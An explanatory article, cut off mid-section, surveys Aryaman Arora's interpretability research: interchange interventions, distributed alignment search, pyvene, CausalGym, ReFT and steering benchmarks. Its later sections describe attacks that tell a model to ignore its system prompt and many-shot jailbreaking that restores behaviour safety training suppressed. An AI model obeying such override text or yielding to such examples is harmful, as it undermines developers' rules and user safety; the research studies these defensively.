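# Aryaman Arora's work on causal interpretability and on benchmarking steering methods

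## Who Arora is, and how interventions test what a network uses

Aryaman Arora is a PhD student in Stanford University's natural language processing group. He works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks, especially language models, arrive at their outputs. He came to it from linguistics. From 2020 to 2023 he studied computer science and linguistics at Georgetown University, where he worked with Nathan Schneider, largely on grammatical annotation and the languages of South Asia. On the *About* page of his website, Arora credits Schneider with shaping the kind of researcher he wanted to be. He spent a summer at ETH Zürich with Ryan Cotterell, which led to a paper on estimating entropy, and in 2022 he interned at Apple, where he worked on Siri bugs in Finnish, Arabic and Russian. He also interned at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and in 2023 he and three co-authors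 published a paper on path patching, a technique for tracing which connections inside a network produce a behaviour. He started at Stanford that September under Christopher Potts and Dan Jurafsky, and by March 2026 he was also a part-time researcher at Transluce.

Most of his work at Stanford starts from the representations inside language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Any one number in the vector usually plays a part in several concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of representations instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "plural" corresponds to one of these directions, and how far a representation extends along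 it indicates whether the concept is present.

Finding a candidate direction from labelled examples can be as simple as subtracting one group's average representation from another's. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a small network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Arora later compared SAEs with simpler methods in the AxBench benchmark.

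### Probes and interchange interventions

Finding a direction that tracks a concept is easier than showing that the model uses it. The traditional tool for finding one is a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's representations. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, describe the usual method, in which researchers label a set of texts, run them through a pretrained model, and train the probe to predict the labels from the representations. They take high accuracy as evidence that the model has learned the labelled property.

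That inference can fail because the classifier is trained separately and can use information that the later layers don't. After "The author near the senators", the last representation probably contains information about both nouns, and a good classifier might recover the grammatical number of either, but only "author" should determine whether the next word is "is" or "are".

An intervention, a deliberate change to a representation while the model runs, closes the gap. The kind that Arora uses most is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of a representation with its value from a run on a different input. In the terms of Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, the input whose run the researcher alters is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is the source. Take these two:

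- Base: "The author near the senators", which calls for "is".
- Source: "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are".

The researcher runs the model on the source sentence and records its representation of "authors" at some layer. The researcher then runs the model on the base sentence up to the same layer, replaces the representation of "author" with the recorded one, and lets the model finish. If the model now favours "are", that representation carried the information the verb depends on. "Senators" appears in both sentences, so it cannot explain the change.

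Swapping the whole vector moves everything that differs between the two runs. To test the number direction alone, one swaps only the component along it. Let a be a direction of length one, and let f(b) and f(s) be the representations from the base and source runs. The new representation is

f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

Suppose "author" scores 3 along a and "authors" scores −2. The intervention subtracts five times a from the representation of "author" and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. If the model's prediction still changes from "is" to "are", the model depends on that one direction.

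Real models do behave much like this. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, manipulated a linear encoding of number in BERT, an early language model, and changed its verbs predictably. They found the encoding at the subject in the embedding layer and at the verb by the final layer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applied the single-axis approach to six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Interventions can also swap SAE features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces number from features at the subject noun to features at the final token and to the choice of verb. There, a measured effect on the verb doesn't show whether a feature acts directly or through other features.

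### Distributed alignment search

In the example above, the number direction was given. Earlier causal methods avoided searching for a direction by swapping groups of individual neurons, assuming that each concept has its own group. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a two-neuron network to show how this approach can fail.

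The network computes a logical AND, so its output should be positive only when both inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. The output is the sum of the neurons minus 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its value from source to base should make the answer true. The copied value is 0.60 and the second neuron stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which is still false. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and then rotating again gives an output of 0.08, which is true, because the network represents the first input along a direction at an angle to the neuron axes.

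Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the angle by training:

1. The researcher states a hypothesis, for instance that the subject's representation at layer 5 holds grammatical number, and chooses how many dimensions it may occupy.
2. The hypothesis yields pairs of base and source inputs, each with the output that a swap ought to produce.
3. Starting from a random rotation, the program rotates both representations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back.
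4. The model completes its run, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the predicted one.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
6. At the end the researcher counts how often a swap gives the predicted output. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while the best brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In a second experiment, on BERT, DAS found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split this variable almost perfectly into two parts that only encoded which words they were. The label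 on a variable can therefore be wrong even when a perfect score shows that the swap works as predicted.

Arora and his co-authors used DAS to show the weakness of probes. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "John walked because", which it always continued with the right pronoun. At every layer and token position, they trained a linear probe for gender and a one-dimensional DAS intervention. The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but DAS could change the pronoun from far fewer places.

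### pyvene

That paper mainly introduced pyvene, an open-source Python library for interventions on any model written in PyTorch, the standard framework for neural networks. Until then, researchers had mostly written new intervention code for each project.

The user describes an intervention in a short configuration that specifies the layer, the component (such as the output of a feed-forward block) and the type of intervention. The types include replacing a value, adding to it, only recording it, and applying a trainable rotation for DAS. When running the model, the user supplies the base input, one or more sources or a fixed vector, the token positions and, optionally, particular dimensions. The configuration contains no program code, so people can save it and share it along with the altered model.

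pyvene uses hooks, which are functions that run whenever the model calls a given component during the forward pass. In an interchange intervention, a "getter" hook saves the chosen representation from the source run. A "setter" hook then writes it into the base run, and later layers compute from the altered value. A recurrent network calls the same component at every time step, so pyvene counts the calls and intervenes only at the intended step. If the intervention has trainable parameters, gradients flow back to them through the frozen model.

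Interventions can also follow one another. In one example, Wu and colleagues moved a representation from "The language of Spain is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", then moved a later representation from that altered run into "The capital of Spain is". The model's top five predictions then included "Italian". They also used about 20 lines of code to reproduce a well-known experiment on where GPT2-XL stores facts. This flexibility reduces speed, which they listed as a limitation.

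In *Recruiting*, Arora names four later libraries that depend on pyvene: causalgym, pyreft (the code for representation finetuning, or ReFT), axbench, and tinylang, which he wrote to compare architectures on toy tasks. He says all of his research depends on this software.

### CausalGym

By early 2024 there were many methods for finding directions, but their inventors had mostly tried them on one-off datasets. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) introduced a common test for them, based on English grammar. The paper won an outstanding paper award at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

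Arora and colleagues built their tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of test suites that check whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. A SyntaxGym item on agreement has four versions, two of them ungrammatical ("The author near the senators are good"). They kept the two grammatical versions, cut each off before the critical word, and treated them as a base and a source with known next words. Each suite had fewer than 50 items, too few to train on, so they turned the items into templates, removed by hand the options that would have made doubtful English, and recombined the remaining parts. They dropped two of the 33 original suites, merged six into three, and added a new task on gendered pronouns, for a total of 29 tasks. These cover agreement, the licensing of words such as "any" and "himself", garden-path sentences, subordinate clauses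 and long-distance dependencies.

They ran the tasks on nine models of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All Pythia models learned from the same data in the same order. Seven methods each had to supply one direction for the swap formula given earlier:

- DAS.
- A linear probe, whose weights serve as the direction.
- Difference-in-means (DiffMean), the average representation for one class minus the average for the other.
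- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects that difference for the spread of the data.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction of greatest variation and uses no labels.
- k-means, which splits the representations into two clusters, also without labels.
- A random direction, as a baseline.

The measure of effect was a log odds-ratio. For a base that calls for "is" and a source that calls for "are", it is

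log [ p(is) / p(are) × p*(are) / p*(is) ]

where p is the model's probability before the intervention and p* the probability after it. Zero means no effect. If the model favoured "is" by nine to one and the swap turned this into nine to one for "are", the score would be the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. For each layer the authors took the position in the sentence with the largest average effect, and then they averaged over layers and tasks. Every method had 400 training examples per task and faced 100 different ones in the evaluation.

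DAS outperformed the other methods by a wide margin at every model size. It had an advantage because it was the only method trained on the model's output after the swap, which is nearly what the benchmark scores. A method trained this way might force an output that the model has no mechanism for. To check, Arora and colleagues added control tasks that replaced the two correct next words with the arbitrary tokens "dog" and "give". No grammatical mechanism links a plural subject to "give". They defined selectivity as a method's effect on the real task minus its effect on the control.

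| Method | 14M: effect | 14M: selectivity | 1B: effect | 1B: selectivity | 6.9B: effect | 6.9B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| DiffMean | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
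| LDA | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The controls removed most of DAS's lead, since DAS could evidently train a single direction to make the model output "dog" or "give". The probe was more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more, and DiffMean, which requires no training, was more selective than DAS from 1.4 billion.

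The results for single tasks are consistent with this. On one task with "ever" and "never", the smallest model got only 38% right, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the entire representation had almost no effect (0.10), as expected if the model has not learned the rule, yet DAS scored 5.50 with one direction. The full swap should already have moved any grammatical information in the representation, so DAS probably found a direction along which a push happens to produce the wanted word, perhaps by putting the model into a state that ordinary text never causes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such interventions as a problem in their own right.

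On the later benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was the best method for locating causal variables and that SAE features were no better for this than plain neurons. (Geiger is also a lead author of the DAS paper.) *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods then improved substantially on earlier results on the same benchmark. That progress is hard to interpret without controls like CausalGym's, because a sufficiently complex non-linear map can reach near-perfect alignment even in models that cannot do the task (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025). Restricting DAS to linear maps reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

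Arora and colleagues also used the benchmark to study how grammar develops during training, by repeating the interventions on saved checkpoints of the billion-parameter Pythia model. One task concerned negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a negation earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if the sentence starts with "The athlete", it needs "some". In the finished model, information about negation moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later layers, where the model used it for the prediction. At training step 1,000, the information moved directly from the first word to the last. The model had begun to route it through "has" by step 2,000 and through "that" by step 3,000.

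The other task was a filler-gap dependency. After "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the sentence must end because "who" already fills the place of the missing object. If "that" replaces "who", a word like "him" must follow. The model took longer to learn this task. A first mechanism was present at step 2,000, but the main verb became part of it only after step 10,000. The authors concluded that both mechanisms emerge in discrete stages. DAS and the probe largely agreed on which positions mattered. This makes the finding more credible than DAS results alone would, because DAS also found effects in the model before any training. The tests covered only English and a single model family.

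### One task, different mechanisms

CausalGym compared methods on a fixed set of models. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) instead used plain interchange interventions to compare kinds of model. A Transformer's attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. State space models require less computation because they carry a running summary of the text forward, but they tend to have trouble retrieving information from earlier in the text.

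The standard test of this is associative recall. The model sees pairs of keys and values and then one key again, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and has to give the matching value, here 3. The authors trained small two-layer models of seven architectures from scratch, with 32 pairs in each text and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Then they corrupted the key in the text, which ruined performance, and restored the original representation at one token at a time, at the entrance to the second layer. If restoring the value token brings the answer back, the first layer must already have stored the key there, and the second layer looks it up. This two-step mechanism is called induction. If restoring the final query token brings it back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer by itself. For the largest models, the probability of the right answer, in per cent, came out as follows:

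| Architecture | No intervention | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based and Mamba both compare well with attention in the first column, scoring within a few points of each other. The interventions show that Based solves the task as a Transformer does, while Mamba solves it differently. This difference also affects the accuracy of single-layer models, which one can measure without examining the models' internals. With one layer, attention and Based failed the task, while Mamba's accuracy rose from 91.25% to 96.25%.

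Arora and colleagues ran a second round of experiments to find out what happens inside Mamba's one layer. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. When they removed the convolution, or shrank it until it covered only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task. Interventions on the convolution's output then showed that in nearly all the successful models it carried the key's information to the next key in the sequence, and that the state space part did only the retrieval. They therefore revised their first interpretation and counted Mamba as performing induction too, compressed into one layer. Calling this induction requires a broad definition of the term, but the choice of definition doesn't affect the finding about how the information moves.

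In associative recall, the value always directly follows its key, which suits a short convolution. Arora and his coauthors therefore devised a harder task, Associative Treecall, which generates texts from a random grammar and asks about pairs that may be some distance apart. Most architectures used the same mechanisms as before. Mamba now performed best, and the largest Mamba still reached 93.4% without the convolution, compared with 92.2% for Based. Restoring the value token in this version of Mamba recovered the answer, so it had switched to the two-layer mechanism that a Transformer uses.

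Induction did not generalise better when the authors held back a fifth of the possible question-and-answer combinations during training. Accuracy fell for every architecture, in attention's case from 95.62% to 68.12%. Attention and Mamba generalised better than most of the others, by different mechanisms. These results come from small models on synthetic data, and the authors left open how far the findings carry over to large models trained on natural text.

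## Changing what a model does: representation finetuning and the effect of examples in the prompt

DAS trains a rotation to test where a model stores a concept, and much the same mathematics can also make a model better at a task. Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task, and most methods do this by changing the model's weights. In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) kept the weights fixed and instead trained interventions on the model's representations. They called this representation finetuning, or ReFT.

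### From swapping values to learning them

The swap formula given earlier moved a representation along one direction. For several directions at once, let each be a row of a matrix R. The swap then becomes

f(b) + Rᵀ(R f(s) − R f(b))

where f(b) and f(s) are again the representations from the base and source runs. The main version of ReFT, called LoReFT, has the same form but needs no source:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

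- h is the representation that the method edits.
- Rh gives the current position of h along each of the r directions in R. These directions have length one and stand at right angles to each other.
- Wh + b gives the new position along each direction. W is a learned matrix and b a learned list of r constants (not the base input).
- Rᵀ turns the r differences between new and current positions back into a full-sized vector, which the method adds to h.

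In the earlier example, the swap moved "author" from 3 to −2 along the number direction. LoReFT with a single direction could make the same edit without a second sentence, if training had set W and b so that Wh + b equals −2 for this h.

LoReFT also has a different training goal from DAS. It learns from ordinary task examples instead of swaps with predicted outcomes. While the model processes a prompt, the intervention edits some of its representations, and gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to make the right answer more probable.

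CausalGym showed that DAS can force outputs for which a model has no mechanism. This is a defect in a test but useful in a training method. In TechTalks' *Stanford’s ReFT fine-tunes LLMs at a fraction of the cost* (2024), Wu and Arora said their earlier work had found subspaces that control behaviour "even when the model has not learned the task", and that this led them to try the approach for control.

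The user chooses which layers to edit and how many tokens to edit at the start and end of the prompt. The method doesn't edit the tokens that the model generates, but they can draw on the edited ones through attention. A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the right-angle condition and the subtraction of Rh. It trains faster but usually scores slightly worse.

LoReFT trains very few numbers. Suppose a model has 32 layers and representations of length 4,096, and r is 8. In each layer, R and W have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each and b has 8, for a total of 65,544. Over 32 layers that is about 2.1 million, or 0.031% of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The usual alternative, LoRA, trains small low-rank additions to the weights. At the same rank, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, almost the same as LoReFT trains for one layer. But LoRA usually modifies several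 matrices per layer, often at a higher rank. The LoRA in the comparison below trained about 56 million numbers in a model of this size.

### ReFT against other finetuning methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested LoReFT on four families of tasks. The scores are average accuracies, except for instruction following, where the score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

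| Task family | Model | LoRA score | LoReFT score | Share trained, LoRA | Share trained, LoReFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826% | 0.031% | 27 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.3 | 0.670% | 0.025% | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 81.8 | 0.826% | 0.031% | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700% | 0.026% | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826% | 0.031% | 27 |
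| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 0.670% | 0.025% | 27 |
| Instruction following | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.1245% | 0.0039% | 32 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 0.239% | 0.015% | 16 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 0.225% | 0.014% | 16 |

The commonsense family consists of eight sets of questions that the model answers without writing out its reasoning. LoReFT also beat DoRA, a stronger relative of LoRA, by 1.3 to 2.1 points on all four models. LoReFT had trained for more passes over the data than the other methods, so the authors repeated the two LLaMA experiments with matched training, and LoReFT still scored higher (79.5 and 83.1). They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and noted that researchers in this field often tune settings on the test data. They tuned LoReFT's settings on separate data, so any resulting bias probably favoured the other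 methods.

On instruction following, LoReFT beat full finetuning of all the weights, which scored 80.9. It still scored 81.9 when trained on only 1,000 examples, a 64th of the data. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for small models, LoReFT scored about the same as LoRA, but full finetuning scored higher on both models.

LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the smaller model got 26.0% right with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. The model writes out its steps before answering these problems. The authors suggested that edits to the prompt's representations lose influence as the output grows longer, and that the tasks were also harder. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the instruction-following answers could be long too. A judge may still prefer one of those answers if it has a small mistake,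 whereas one mistake in a calculation usually makes the final number wrong.

The authors called ReFT's success a serious challenge to interpretability work that studies neurons one at a time, because editing a few directions spread across many neurons was enough to make a base model follow instructions. They also acknowledged that the edits may create new causal pathways in the model. If so, good ReFT scores are weak evidence about how the unedited model works.

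### Prompt-only edits and long outputs

On his *Recruiting* page, Arora suggested using ReFT to repeat a set of LoRA experiments by the company Thinking Machines, and looking for ways to keep long texts coherent when intervening on representations. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) took up both suggestions. Its title page lists Arora and Andrew Lanpouthakoun as equal contributors.

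PreFT is mainly meant to make serving faster. Suppose a company serves one model to many users, each with a personal adapter (a small set of trained additions, such as a LoRA or a ReFT). The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill, which is limited by computing power. It then generates one token at a time, which is limited by how fast data can be moved from memory. In this second stage the hardware handles many users' requests together, and loading a different adapter for each one slows generation. PreFT applies the adapter to every prompt token, then discards it before generation begins. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, the ReFT version had 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA, and a prompt-only LoRA had 1.87 times. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues concluded that performance per trained parameter, on which LoReFT had done so well, is the wrong thing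 to optimise for this use.

Their evidence on quality is less clear. After supervised finetuning on a general instruction dataset, prompt-only adapters had a higher loss than all-token adapters of the same size. Across 16 comparisons on three downstream benchmarks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). However, the all-token version scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter model, by about 1.5 points on average, so this is only weak evidence that the two perform equally well. After reinforcement learning on maths and code, the prompt-only versions scored 2.0 points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. The largest gaps were again on GSM8K, and the authors had no clear explanation for them.

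To study long outputs, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write texts of a requested length, up to tens of thousands of tokens. They expected the influence of a prompt-only adapter to fade as the text went on, until the model returned to its original behaviour. With prompt-only LoRA the influence did not fade, and the model kept to the requested length as well as it did with ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only DiReFT failed. The model wrote far too much whatever length the prompt asked for, and most outputs for requests of 2,000 words or more reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. DiReFT on all tokens improved on the original model. The fading that the ReFT paper had proposed does not explain the failure of prompt-only DiReFT, and controlling long texts by editing only the prompt's representations remains unsolved.

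### A better objective for steering

Representation steering pushes a model's output towards a concept, usually by adding a steering vector, a single direction, to the model's representations. On AxBench, a benchmark that the next section describes, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than such interventions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), with Arora as third author, tried to narrow that gap by changing the training objective.

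Each of their training examples has an instruction x, an ordinary answer y and a steered answer yᶜ. In one, the instruction asks for minor noble houses in a fantasy series and the concept is online gambling, so the steered answer describes the houses in casino terms. The standard objective raises the probability of yᶜ and ignores y. The new one, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares the two answers in both directions:

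Δ⁺ = β⁺ log p⁺(yᶜ | x) / |yᶜ| − log p⁺(y | x) / |y|

Δ⁻ = β⁻ log p⁻(y | x) / |y| − log p⁻(yᶜ | x) / |yᶜ|

Here p⁺ is the model's probability with the vector added, p⁻ is its probability after an intervention that removes any positive component along the vector, and |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function. This trains the vector so that the steered answer scores higher than the ordinary one when the vector is added, and lower when it is removed. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x) in the unedited model, so training gives the most weight to steered answers that are improbable under that model. An earlier preference method, BiPO, compares each answer's probability with its probability in the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that this keeps the model too close to its normal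 behaviour, and BiPO scored very poorly in their tests.

A language model scored each output from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the combined scores.

| Model and concept set | Prompting | Vector, standard objective | Vector, RePS | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
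| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.436 |

RePS improved the vectors on every model, but the gains on the two largest were only 0.011 and 0.041, and repeated runs of the same configuration could differ by as much as 0.05. Prompting still did much better on every model above 2 billion parameters. LoReFT did well on the small models and nearly collapsed on the largest. The authors had not tuned it at 27 billion parameters because that would have taken an impractical number of runs, so poor settings may explain part of the collapse. Vectors trained with the standard objective were better at detecting concepts than those trained with RePS.

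The same vectors suppress a concept when applied in reverse. Prompting did this better under normal conditions, scoring 1.297 on the 12-billion-parameter model against 1.035 for RePS. But when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, prompting fell to 0.427, while RePS scored 0.870 on the same set of rules. Larger models were easier to attack in this way, apparently because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. In a second attack, the prompt contained up to 200 examples of the model breaking the rule. The vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt in its usual place at the start, and about as well as one placed after the user's message. The rules were all harmless ones about form, such as a ban on hashtags, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector would protect against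 dangerous requests.

### A law for examples in the prompt

That second attack works through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. More examples usually improve its performance. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived a formula for this improvement in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), which they presented at the COLM conference in 2025.

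They treated the model as if it were working out which of several tasks it faces. Before any examples, task m has a prior probability ρₘ. If task m is the right one, an example like those in the prompt has probability Pₘ. The derivation assumes that all n examples are identical, so together they have probability Pₘⁿ under task m. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task m after n examples is

Pₘⁿ ρₘ / Σ Pⱼⁿ ρⱼ

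where the sum runs over all tasks j. To predict the next example, the model averages the Pₘ, weighting each task by this new probability. That multiplies each term in the numerator by one more Pₘ:

p(next example) = Σ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ ρₘ / Σ Pₘⁿ ρₘ

Real examples contain many tokens and vary in how informative they are, so the final law replaces n with Kn. The constant K, called the learning efficiency, measures how much a single example counts.

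Suppose a model has two tasks, and its training favours one and disfavours the other. Every example in the prompt comes from the disfavoured task, and has probability 0.8 under that task and 0.4 under the favoured one. If K is 1, each example doubles the odds of the disfavoured task. The table shows two such models, with priors of 1% and 0.1% for the disfavoured task.

| Examples | Prior 1%: probability of disfavoured task | Prior 1%: next example | Prior 0.1%: probability of disfavoured task | Prior 0.1%: next example |
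|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.404 | 0.1% | 0.400 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.498 | 3.1% | 0.412 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 0.765 | 50.6% | 0.602 |
| 15 | 99.7% | 0.799 | 97.0% | 0.788 |

Cutting the prior to a tenth delays the change by only three or four examples, because the odds grow exponentially with the number of examples. If training instead changed the probabilities under each task, so that the examples had probability 0.4 under both, no number of them would shift the odds.

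Arora and colleagues compared the law with two power laws from earlier work and a logistic curve. They first trained small GPT-2-style models, of up to 114 million parameters, on artificial sequences from five random processes. All four laws fitted the whole curve about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049, against 0.062 for the better power law. This advantage depended on a simplification that forces some of the probabilities to be equal. Without it, the error rose to 0.182, the highest of all. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, which matches the training data, and longer examples gave a higher K.

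For seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the simple power law. The Bayesian law had the second-lowest error, 0.163, but most of the differences were not significant, so its main advantage is that its constants can be interpreted.

### Why many examples can undo safety training

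Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a behaviour that safety training was meant to suppress. The law offers an explanation. If safety training lowers only the prior of the behaviour and leaves the model's knowledge of it intact, enough examples will bring the behaviour back.

Arora and colleagues could test this directly in their small models, because they knew what the models had learned. They finetuned the models on only one of the five processes. With enough data, the prior shifted abruptly to that process, and larger models needed more data for this shift. But the models' probabilities for sequences from the other four processes also fell, so heavy finetuning changed knowledge as well as priors. DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one output over another, affected knowledge even more. It lowered the probabilities even for sequences from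 the favoured process, and all four laws fitted less well as training went on.

The evidence from large models is more limited. The authors compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a set of harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits. In the fitted law, the instruction-tuned version had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours. But with enough examples, the probability of those behaviours rose close to its maximum in both versions. The authors concluded that real instruction tuning changes priors and leaves knowledge of the tasks in place, perhaps because developers use much less computation for it than for the original training.

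That conclusion depends on treating the fitted constants as facts about the model. Laws without a prior fit the same curves equally well, and Arora and colleagues stated that they had not proved language models to be Bayesian. They directly observed the suppressed behaviour return, but the division into prior and knowledge is an interpretation. Checking it would require looking inside the model for something that acts as a prior, which they left to future work.

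## AxBench and the dispute over sparse autoencoders

By late 2024 SAEs had become the most popular tool in interpretability, largely because of striking demonstrations. In the best known, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. Few researchers had checked whether a simpler method, such as prompting the model to talk about the bridge, would work better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* to test this. Wu and Arora contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the ICML conference.

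### How the benchmark works

AxBench tests concept detection and steering at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Google DeepMind had released SAEs for these models, called GemmaScope, and the website Neuronpedia lists a short label for each SAE feature, usually written by a language model. Wu and colleagues used 500 of these labels per layer as concepts. Each concept therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it, which favours SAEs if the labels are right.

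The other methods learn from 144 synthetic examples per concept. For half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers ordinary instructions and works the concept into its answers. The other half are Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions. The detection test uses about 72 further texts per concept, including hard negatives, which contain a related word in a different sense, such as a bank that lends money when the concept is river banks.

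In detection, each method scores the tokens of a text and combines the scores into one for the whole text. The benchmark reports the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1. The text with the concept scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

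In steering, the model answers ten instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. As in the RePS experiments, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) printed some answers that show the effect of the harmonic mean. When they steered Gemma towards alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. The judge gave 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered it towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 2, 0 and 1. The ordinary average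 would be 1, but the harmonic mean falls to 0 because the reciprocal of a score grows without limit as the score approaches zero, so a method can't make up for ignoring the question by mentioning the concept more often.

### Three ways to find a direction

Let h be the model's representation of a token and α the steering strength.

- **DiffMean** scales the difference between the averages of the positive and negative examples to length one. With this direction w, the detection score is h·w and steering replaces h with h + αw.
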